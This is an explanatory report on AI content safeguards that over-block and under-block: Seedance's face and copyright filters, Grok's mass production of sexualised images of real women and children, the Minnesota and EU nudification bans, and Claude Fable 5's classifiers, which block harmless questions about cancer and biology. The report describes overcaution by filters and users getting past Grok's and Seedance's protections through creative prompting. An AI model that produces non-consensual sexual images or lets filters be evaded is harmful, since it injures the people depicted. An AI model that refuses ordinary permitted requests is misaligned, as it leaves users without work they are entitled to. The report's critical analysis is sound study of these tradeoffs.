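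One restriction stopped users from making videos out of any image or footage that contained a real face. Software can detect a face fairly reliably, but it can't tell from a photo whether the person agreed to appear in a video. A ban on all real faces makes it unnecessary to check for consent. It blocks a still of Tom Cruise, but also a photo that a baker took of herself behind her counter and wants to animate.

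CapCut was trying to attract customers like the baker. In the same announcement, it recommended Seedance to small businesses and to people who want to "enhance, or correct their own uploaded footage", much of which presumably shows people. The filter correctly detects a face when it blocks her, so the over-blocking comes from a rule that is too broad. CapCut described the restriction as part of the "initial rollout". OpenAI had started Sora with a similar limit and later let users upload photos of people who had consented.

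CapCut also said it would block unauthorised generation of intellectual property. The MPA had complained about videos of Shrek, SpongeBob, Darth Vader and Deadpool, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026). The article also mentions tests in which creative prompting still produced "likeness-adjacent" characters, which evoke a famous figure without reproducing it exactly. It does not say who ran the tests or how often such prompting worked.

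Some of those results may not have been failures, since nobody owns the general idea of a grumpy green ogre. A filter strict enough to stop everything that resembles Shrek would also stop some original ogres.

The safeguards may also have depended on how people accessed the model. Developers could use Seedance through ByteDance's cloud services or through outside companies such as Higgsfield. DeepLearning.AI found it unclear whether CapCut's protections applied to videos made through those outside companies.

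On 31 July ByteDance announced the video model Seedance 2.5 and a new image model, Seedream 5.0 Pro. Seedance users could now supply up to 50 reference files and text inputs for a single clip, and any image or video among them might contain a protected character. Dreamina (2026), ByteDance's AI creation service, listed watermarks, blocked prompts, content moderation and user reports among the safeguards. For copyright, it promised technology to block unauthorised generation, supported by monitoring, user reports and work with rights holders.

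CapCut had described its copyright safeguards in almost the same words in the spring. ByteDance may have improved the filter a great deal since, but the descriptions don't show how. The July announcement left out the ban on uploads with real faces and instead prohibited "the unauthorized use of likeness". ByteDance may have begun to accept uploads showing people who consent, or it may just have written a shorter list. ByteDance said the safeguards had gone through "extensive stress-testing" but gave no figures for missed violations or for harmless requests blocked.

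### What the August memorandum commits each side to

ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August 2026. According to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), it sets out a "shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on models such as Seedance and Seedream. It covers their use in TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others". It is unclear from that phrase whether the memorandum also covers outside companies that sell access to the models.

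The published commitments are general. ByteDance agreed to maintain and keep strengthening its safeguards, and the MPA agreed to keep working with it on them as the technology develops, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). ByteDance also said that newer versions of its models already had stronger protections, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

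The Motion Picture Association (MPA) seems to have given up little in return. Neither side's statement mentions a promise not to sue, and the MPA's *Fostering Responsible Innovation* says the association is still monitoring ByteDance for infringement.

Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the two sides did not share specific details. Outsiders therefore don't know which characters ByteDance has to block, how well the filter has to work, how quickly the company must act on a studio's complaint or what happens if it fails. They also don't know whether the memorandum allows for parody or lets users challenge a refusal. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* pointed out that ByteDance could quietly loosen undisclosed guardrails.

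The Next Web also read the agreement as mainly covering what the models produce, not the studios' complaint that ByteDance trained the models on films without permission. The agreement is not a licence, so it doesn't pay the studios for past training or give users permission to make videos of Darth Vader.

The outlet called output filters "the easy part" of the dispute and a solvable engineering problem. That seems too optimistic, because Sora blocked Dracula but allowed *Star Wars* spacecraft.

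Users had no seat at these negotiations, and neither side had much reason to press for a limit on wrongful blocks.

### Midjourney's defence in court

Disney and Universal accuse Midjourney of direct and secondary infringement, holding it responsible for its own copying and its users'. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* put Midjourney's revenue at about $300 million in 2024 and its users at nearly 21 million. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit in September 2025 over characters including Superman and Bugs Bunny (O'Brien, 2025, *Warner Bros. Sues Midjourney For AI-Generated Images of Superman, Bugs Bunny*).

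Warner Bros. wants a permanent injunction and Midjourney's profits. Instead of the profits, it could claim damages within a fixed range for each work, according to Piracy Monitor's *Warner Bros. Discovery sues Midjourney AI platform provider for massive copyright infringement*. The studio alleged that Midjourney had recently removed some copyright protections, according to *Warner Bros. sues Midjourney to stop AI knockoffs of Batman, Scooby-Doo*. If so, Midjourney once had some kind of copyright filter and chose to weaken it. In the Disney case, however, Midjourney said it had no measures specific to the plaintiffs' works. Both could be true, since the two suits concern different studios' characters.

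Midjourney says that its model, like a human artist, generates new images from patterns it has learned rather than reproducing its training material. It also argues that it can't actively police tens of millions of users, according to Bloomberg Government.

Midjourney's overall defence is fair use. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. James Lorin Silverberg, a lawyer quoted in *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), said AI companies had won some earlier cases over training. Either the courts found the training transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose, or the copyright owners failed to prove that fair use didn't apply, partly because they couldn't show market harm.

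Those rulings may not help Midjourney much with the images it produces. A court could accept that training on images of Darth Vader was fair use and still find that a new picture of him infringes copyright. The studios may also find market harm easier to prove, because they earn money by licensing their characters. Although Disney's deal with OpenAI was abandoned, it showed that an AI company was willing to take a licence.

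Midjourney has tried to make the studios' use of AI part of the case. In a filing on 29 June 2026, it argued that if the studios train AI models on other people's copyrighted works, this is "powerful evidence" that their industry considers the practice fair. It also accused them of "unclean hands", a defence that can deny some remedies to a party that has behaved wrongly in the matter. The court had refused in mid-June to make the studios disclose how they use AI, and Midjourney asked for a review of that ruling. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called Midjourney's actions a "fishing expedition".

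ByteDance and the MPA reached their agreement about six months after Seedance 2.0 came out. Disney and Universal's lawsuit against Midjourney has taken longer. In late September, more than 15 months after the studios sued, the court was still arranging for them to inspect Midjourney's training data. But the lawsuit has made some facts about Midjourney's filters public, because the company had to respond to the studios' allegations in writing. ByteDance has disclosed much less about how its copyright filter works.

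The Next Web suggested that Hollywood negotiated with ByteDance because US courts can't easily reach the company, which made the outcome of a lawsuit uncertain. That can't be the whole explanation, since the studios that sued Midjourney in June 2025 also sued MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, that September. MiniMax had advertised its Hailuo video service as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", which helped the studios argue that it was encouraging infringement.

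### The VN.ai audit

VN.ai, a start-up that sells checks of generative AI for copyright violations, published its first quarterly audit in October 2026. It tested 15 models, according to *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a summary on the Russian film site Фильм Про. VN.ai checked whether each model produced characters that belong to studios, and whether it put those characters in unsuitable scenes, such as ones with violence or drug use. It calls the second check brand safety.

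All 15 models produced a protected character at least once even when the prompt didn't name the character. A filter that only checks for names would miss such prompts.

| Model | What VN.ai found | What the studios had done |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v8.1 | Produced studio characters more often than any other model; broke brand-safety standards on 37% of text prompts | Sued in June and September 2025 |
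| MiniMax H3 | Broke brand-safety standards in 55% of cases when making video from an image | Sued in September 2025 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Produced protected characters, but had improved noticeably since the studios' letters | Sent letters in February 2026; the MPA signed the memorandum in August |

The two percentages don't show whether Midjourney or MiniMax has the better filter, because Midjourney's comes from text prompts and MiniMax's comes from turning an existing image into a video. If the source image already shows Batman, the model only has to keep him in the video. Both figures count only unsuitable scenes, so neither is the share of all test prompts that produced a protected character. Фильм Про also doesn't report how many prompts VN.ai used or how many were attempts to provoke a violation, so the figures don't show how often such scenes appear in ordinary use.

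The Seedance result is weaker evidence than the other two because the summary gives no rate before or after the letters. An improvement is plausible because ByteDance added filters under threat of legal action and then replaced the model. MiniMax is a useful comparison because it released H3 on the same day as Seedance 2.5, according to *바이트댄스 시댄스 2.5·미니맥스 H3, 같은 날 출시…참조파일 50개 대 벤치마크 2위* (송, 2026). So Seedance's improvement probably wasn't due only to the model being newer.

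Three companies are too few to show that negotiation produces better filters than lawsuits. The studios may instead have sued the companies that were already least willing to filter.

VN.ai has a commercial interest in finding violations, because violations give studios and AI companies a reason to buy its checks. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but an independent group should repeat the test with published prompts. VN.ai's founder, Nelson Chu, blamed the violations on the developers' commercial interest, arguing that famous characters attract users and persuade them to pay. That explanation fits Sora's first weeks, when cartoon characters filled the feed.

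### Harmless requests the audit doesn't count

VN.ai's results measure only under-blocking, so a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score. Suppose two filters each receive 100 requests for Superman and 100 for original heroes in capes. Both block 90 of the Superman requests, but the first blocks 5 of the requests for original heroes and the second blocks 60. The two filters would score the same on an audit that counts only protected characters, although the second would be much less useful to people drawing their own comics.

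The brand-safety measure has a different problem, because parody often depends on putting a character somewhere its owner wouldn't. A drawing of a cartoon mascot with a cigarette might comment on how companies market to children, and a court might well consider it fair use, but VN.ai's standard would presumably count it as a violation. A picture of the same mascot at a birthday party would pass the check, even though it might be the clearer infringement.

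Licences also make infringing outputs harder to count. If a studio's own marketing team used Seedance to animate one of its characters, the output would look the same as an infringing one.

ByteDance gave no false positive rate for its copyright filter in either the CapCut or the Dreamina announcement, so the announcements don't show how often Seedance blocks original characters. VN.ai could estimate this by adding matched harmless prompts to its next quarterly test, such as an original caped hero for each Superman prompt and a public-domain vampire for each prompt about a modern film monster.

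## Grok: limits on sexualised images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI restricted the image tools of its Grok chatbot in January 2026, after users made sexualised pictures of women and children from real photos. Grok runs in its own app and on X, Musk's social network. Some users had already been complaining about over-blocking since October 2025. After the January restrictions, Minnesota and the European Union passed laws against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people.

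### Three million images in eleven days

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photos with only a short instruction, according to an article on Newswav. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that people flooded Grok's X account with requests to undress women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. Musk reposted generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

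The Times found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It counted 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all the images from those 11 days, that is about 3 million sexualised images.

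The two estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH counted men and children as well as women and covered two more days. Its figure for women alone was just under 2 million.

CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, because it is based on roughly 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be more than 1,700 images a day. An automated classifier can also misjudge whether someone is 17 or 20.

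CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly, to include people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that CCDH also did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. The 3 million therefore include some pictures that nobody would object to, such as one of a man who put himself in a bikini as a joke. But both estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, so they leave out anything people made privately in the Grok app.

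### The January restrictions

xAI's first restriction, on 9 January, was to limit the image feature to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images, and a paying customer is easier to trace. But it didn't separate harmful edits from harmless ones. Someone without a subscription could no longer remove a lamp post from a holiday photo, while a subscriber could still undress a colleague.

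On 14 January X added technical limits meant to stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. xAI also blocked the feature in places where such images were illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

The clothing rule covers nudity and also forbids putting a real person in a bikini. That makes sense given what users were requesting in December, but it also stops a woman from seeing herself in a swimsuit before she buys it. Like Seedance's ban on real faces, the rule applies whether or not the person agreed. It is much narrower, though, because users can still put real people in other clothes, such as a winter coat.

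The location block is harder to defend as protection for the people in the photos. If it depends on the user's location, as such blocks normally do, it doesn't protect a woman whose country bans these images from someone editing her photo in a country that doesn't. Some governments also acted against Grok as a whole, and Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block it.

The January limits also differed between X and the separate Grok app. CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, eight days after X tightened its rules, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the app reportedly still undressed real people in images. A company can filter one product without filtering another that uses the same model.

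By autumn xAI had told an appeals court that Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, had "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualised images of real people. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the company had also begun suing users who it alleges evaded those protections. The lawsuits may deter some people, but in bringing them xAI is also saying that some users got past its filters.

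### Which complaints were about harmless requests

Early complaints from Grok users were less sympathetic than those of the person who made the stuffed-toy film on Sora. xAI had marketed a "Spicy" mode for explicit content, and many who complained in October 2025 had been using Grok to make sexual videos from uploaded images. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology site that collects users' complaints, reported on 29 October that xAI had tightened moderation in waves. One user said almost anything had worked before 15 October and some requests still got through until the 27th, after which Grok began to reject even cartoon breasts.

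Whether this was over-blocking depends on what the uploaded images showed. If they showed real people who hadn't consented, the filter was right to block the videos, and xAI's January rule now forbids at least some of them. If they showed drawings or invented adults, the filter was probably blocking lawful material, though a company may reasonably decide not to offer pornography. PiunikaWeb's article doesn't describe the images in enough detail to tell which complaints fall into which group.

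Two of the October complaints suggest a wider problem. One user wrote that Grok had stopped turning any uploaded images into videos. Others said they had uploaded an innocent photo of two people sitting side by side and asked for a normal video, but Grok made one in which the two start kissing.

If moderation blocked such a video, the output filter had classified it correctly, but the user's harmless request still failed. Raising the filter's threshold would have let the unwanted video through, so xAI would have had to fix the model that generated it.

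The October tightening did not prevent the December wave. The complaints were mostly about making videos from uploaded images, while the December feature edited photos on X. xAI may have filtered the two separately or loosened its rules in between.

The complaints of 30 April 2026 are better evidence of over-blocking. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), subscribers began to see a "Content Moderated" notice when they tried to edit pictures that Grok had generated, even for minor edits and fully clothed characters. One user was only trying to keep a character's appearance consistent from scene to scene. The characters were invented, so the rule about real people in revealing clothing didn't apply.

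Other users in the same discussion wanted nudity. One complained that they could add clothes to a generated figure but not take them off again. This request didn't involve a real person either, so the complaint is about how much sexual content xAI should allow and shouldn't count as evidence that ordinary edits failed.

A software fault seems a more likely cause of the failed image edits than the stricter rules many users assumed xAI had introduced. People could still generate images from scratch, and a new policy on sexual content would presumably have applied to both generation and editing. Some users blamed a new "Agent" feature that xAI was testing, and one posted what looked like a support message promising a fix. PiunikaWeb doubted the message because X has no live chat support. On 1 May users said that explicit edits were working again in the Imagine tab, though edits through chat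 or the agent still triggered the filter.

PiunikaWeb also mentioned that Grok had mistakenly locked people out of their accounts with messages about child sexual abuse material. If that is accurate, these false positives were worse than a failed edit, because users lost access to their accounts and were accused of a serious crime. The article doesn't give the number of affected users.

Some harmless edits failed in April, and probably some in October, but the October complaints came mainly from people who had lost sexual content. Both articles rely on Reddit posts and neither provides a set of prompts that others could rerun, so they can't show what share of Grok's blocks were mistakes.

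### Minnesota bans the tool

The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images after a request. A Minnesota law, the Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, targets the software that makes them. It forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video, or doing it for them. It also bans advertising such services. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). It took effect on 1 August.

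An image counts as nudified if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone has altered or generated it to show an "intimate part" that did not appear in an original image of an identifiable person.
2. It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person.

The law uses the state criminal code's definition of an intimate part, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. It exempts services that require real technical or artistic skill from the user, which presumably protects conventional photo editors. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, as well as punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

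The text has no exception for consent, so it appears to cover a woman who nudifies her own photo. It also has no defence for a company that reasonably tried to prevent misuse, although a court might decide that a company doesn't "allow" something it tried to block. Suppose a service receives a million nudification requests a year and its filter stops 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 could cost it up to $500 million, while the law has no penalty for wrongly blocking a beach photo. Such a company would be wise to set a very low threshold for blocking, or to switch the feature off.

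xAI chose to withdraw features. It told the court that it would suspend some for users in Minnesota, as MPR News (2026) reported, and Grok had already changed in the state by September, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. This lends some support to xAI's argument that the law stops harmless uses. But xAI decided how much to switch off, and it was trying to win a lawsuit at the time.

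### Shirtless men and dinosaurs

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment because it is overbroad, meaning that it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech along with the harmful images. In a court filing quoted in MLex's *xAI seeks preliminary injunction against enforcement of Minnesota ban on 'nudification'* (2026), the company said the law "punishes a large amount of innocuous and protected speech". Its examples included shirtless men and harmless pictures in swimwear, according to TechSpot. xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 nudified images could owe $50 billion. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

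Minnesota replied that it was trying to stop a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. xAI's complaint had described kindergarten teachers using Grok Imagine to make dinosaur colouring pages, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) answered that the ban does not apply to images of T. rexes or triceratopses.

The state is right about dinosaurs, since a triceratops is not an identifiable individual. The shirtless men are a better example for xAI. If someone edits a photo of a man in a suit to show him on a beach in swimming trunks, the new image realistically shows a chest and thighs that the original did not. Read literally, the definition might cover that image, even if the man made the edit himself. A court could read the law more narrowly, but a company facing $500,000 per image might not want to wait for a ruling.

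xAI's own policies weaken its complaint somewhat. The January rule against putting real people in revealing clothing would block the same beach picture, at least if the filter treats men and women alike. The legal difference is that the First Amendment restricts governments and not companies. xAI is also free to change its own rule, and doesn't owe the state anything each time its filter misses an image.

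The courts have mostly dealt with narrower questions so far. District Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued, finding that the delay suggested xAI did not really fear irreparable harm. He also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images, so the remaining dispute is whether the law goes further than it needs to. A few days later he refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

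The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed and put the law on hold on 2 October. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order helps xAI, but it doesn't show whether the judges think the law is overbroad.

### The EU ban allows for consent and reasonable safeguards

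The European Union added its ban to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, break the rules in either of two situations:

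- They intend the system to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and correct misuse.

The first covers a website that sells fake nudes, while the second is relevant to a general image tool such as Grok. The regulation's introductory notes list possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways to report abuse. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces the chance of making it, so a single failure doesn't automatically put a provider in breach. An organisation that uses someone else's AI system breaks the rules only if its purpose is to make forbidden material.

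| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts covered | Includes groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts |
| Consent of the person shown | No exception in the text | Explicit consent makes the image lawful |
| Reasonable safeguards | No express defence | Protect a provider that didn't intend the misuse |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 per unlawful access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
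| Status in early December 2026 | On hold since 2 October | In effect since 2 December |

The penalty figures for the EU come from Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

EU legislators anticipated several of the harmless uses that xAI raised in Minnesota. The regulation does not cover cartoonish bodies, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, or changes to an existing nude picture that don't make it more explicit, such as a new background. It allows clothing try-on apps and medical simulations if they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented. Authorised testers may also try to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to check its safeguards. Companies need such tests to measure how often their filters fail.

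The EU ban's narrower definition also excludes some of the images that caused the scandal. It doesn't cover an image that puts a woman in a bikini without her consent unless the image shows her intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, although xAI's own rule forbids such images on X. CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised, so the ban would not cover an unknown share of its 3 million images.

Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban could be too broad, especially for open-source AI, which other people can download and modify. It argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else circumvents them. The regulation partly addresses this concern by requiring only reasonable measures and taking account of how a provider distributes its system. But providers must still anticipate foreseeable attempts to get around their filters and respond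 to reported misuse. Enforcement decisions will probably have to settle how much over-blocking a "reasonable" safeguard may cause.

EU legislators described the ban as a justified and proportionate limit on free expression. Some critics worry more that nobody will enforce it. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). These sites should be the easy cases, since their purpose is to make fake nudes. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that in late November 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

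The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). The Commission was also investigating Grok under an older law, the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argued that the Act should already have helped prevent the scandal, and asked whether Europe needed more AI rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

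## Claude Fable 5: safety classifiers that blocked harmless questions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that kept it from answering most questions about biology. Within two days users were reporting blocks on simple questions about cancer and a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". Film studios had pushed OpenAI and ByteDance to filter more, but Anthropic chose to over-block mainly because it feared helping someone attack computer systems or build a biological weapon. In August it retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer blocks in that subject.

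### Passing the question to a weaker model

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, the two models in the title are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers for three subjects:

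- Cybersecurity, including finding and exploiting software flaws and other steps of an attack.
- Biology and chemistry, where most requests of any kind set off the classifier.
- Distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In software that other developers built on Fable, a flagged request stopped and returned a reason, unless the developer had set up a second model as a fallback.

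The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A question about formatting a spreadsheet could therefore fall back to Opus because the spreadsheet contains a column of toxicity data. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may not help because the flagged message is still in the conversation and the classifier can read it again.

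A fallback is a milder form of over-blocking than Sora's refusals, since the user still gets an answer. Users lose almost nothing on a simple question, such as what a protein is, because Opus 4.8 can answer it too. They lose more on long, difficult tasks, where Anthropic said Fable's lead over its other models was largest. Most public complaints were about simple questions, which make the errors obvious but probably understate what a working biologist lost.

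### Why Anthropic blocked most of biology

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company no longer trusted that approach, partly because it worried about well-funded groups using its models for dangerous research and partly because the new model was better at real laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without being trained for the task. Gene therapies use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

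Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes another worrying result. Six biologists with doctorates (three generalists and three specialists) each worked with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the generalists' teams outscored all three specialists' teams. The sample was very small, and the task was defensive. Anthropic concluded that the model still couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but called this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models.

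Harmless and dangerous biology can also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning harm can describe their work as ordinary drug research. Anthropic calls such requests dual-use, meaning the answer could serve either purpose.

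Anthropic's solution, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a "safety margin". The company deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked clearly safe would pass. A disguised dangerous request then has to look clearly safe, not just probably harmless, to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

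Anthropic said it launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists were arguably no worse off than before the launch, since Opus 4.8 was still available. But Anthropic also gained, because it could start selling Fable to programmers, banks and law firms before solving the biology problem.

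### Cancer, protein and "hello!"

For Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked Fable simple questions about cancer, including what some of the types are and how misinformation about the disease spreads online. Claude quickly switched to Opus 4.8. Blocking the question about types of cancer was consistent with Anthropic's very broad rule, because the question is about biology. The misinformation question is about people and social media, so if it caused a switch, the classifier made a mistake even under that rule.

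The "hello!" case comes from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes his bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Famulare wrote that Fable fell back to Opus on the first turn of "essentially every session on my account", including one in which he had typed only the greeting. He had checked that the conversation contained no files or project code.

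Something tied to Famulare's account seems a more likely cause than the word "hello", which would have triggered the switch for other users too. It may have been Claude's memory, since a disease modeller's stored notes might mention epidemics, but Claburn doesn't report a confirmed cause. Famulare also called the switch "silent", although Anthropic had promised to tell users about every fallback.

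Claburn found other reports in the tool's public bug tracker. In one, Fable had refused to help edit the CV of someone who designs secure software, and in another, a user asked Anthropic to allow work on management systems for non-research laboratories. On X, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the word "cancer" alone set off the biology filter. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* reports that a shopping list and RNA data from sheep were also blocked.

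Professionals also complained about the filters more broadly. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, objected that they were so sensitive that "even medical questions are often blocked", in a post that Reece (2026) reproduced. Security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits were too strict for legitimate security work, according to AI Catalog's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 then apologizes*. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

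Some of the errors didn't last. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Anthropic may already have adjusted the classifier, or the question may have scored close to the threshold, as the stuffed toys perhaps did on Sora.

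Many users hardly noticed the classifiers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, reports barely encountering them. This fits Anthropic's account that most sessions went smoothly.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts each session once, however many of its requests fall back, and includes correct blocks as well as mistakes. If nearly all sessions were harmless, the filters can't have wrongly interrupted much more than 5% of the harmless ones, so the figure is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate rather than the rate itself.

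Claburn thought it unclear whether the actual false positive rate was above or below 5%, with good reason. Anthropic published its "early data" on release day, so the data must have come mostly or entirely from people who had Fable before the public did. The early customers Anthropic quoted had mainly tested the model on programming, finance and legal work. The public would presumably ask more about symptoms and biology homework.

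Developments Today, summarising another report, gave a far smaller figure of 0.05%, which it attributed to Anthropic and described as the share of queries that fall back. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't contain this number. The company may have given it to a journalist, or someone may have misreported the 5% figure.

Both figures could be right, because a session can contain many queries. If each query has an independent 0.05% chance of falling back, a session of 100 queries has about a 4.9% chance of at least one fallback, compared with 0.5% for a ten-query chat. Programming tools can easily send the model 100 requests in one session, so the two figures would be consistent if much of the early use was programming. The query figure may also understate the effect on users, because when a conversation stays on Opus after a fallback, Opus may answer the next twenty questions too, but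 only one fallback is counted.

AI Catalog repeated a third figure, attributed to The Decoder, that the filters block roughly 9% of all requests. This figure probably comes from a test rather than from ordinary use. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Because the exam has many science questions, the result is a poor guide to how often ordinary requests are blocked, but it does show how much the block rate depends on the subject.

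| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Anthropic's launch announcement |
| 0.05% | Queries that fall back | Developments Today, attributing it to Anthropic |
| 9% | Exam questions that Fable refused | Tests on Humanity's Last Exam |
| 0.03% | Traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard on AI development to affect | Anthropic's original system card |

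The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose 100,000 people each have 20 sessions, and 4% of all those sessions include a fallback. Each person might get a fallback about once every 25 sessions. Or 3,000 people who work in biology and security could get one in 95% of their sessions, while everyone else gets one in about 1.2% of theirs. Both cases average 4%, which is within Anthropic's limit. Famulare, whose job is modelling disease, sounds like someone who would be in the heavily blocked group.

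Such people could be identified only if Anthropic published the rate by profession or subject, or at least the share of accounts with a fallback in more than half of their sessions. Anthropic presumably has the data, because under a policy introduced with Fable 5 it keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives.

The "very low rates of over-refusal" reported in the system card describe how the model itself answered harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. A separate classifier can still pass a question about cancer to Opus, even if the model would have answered it.

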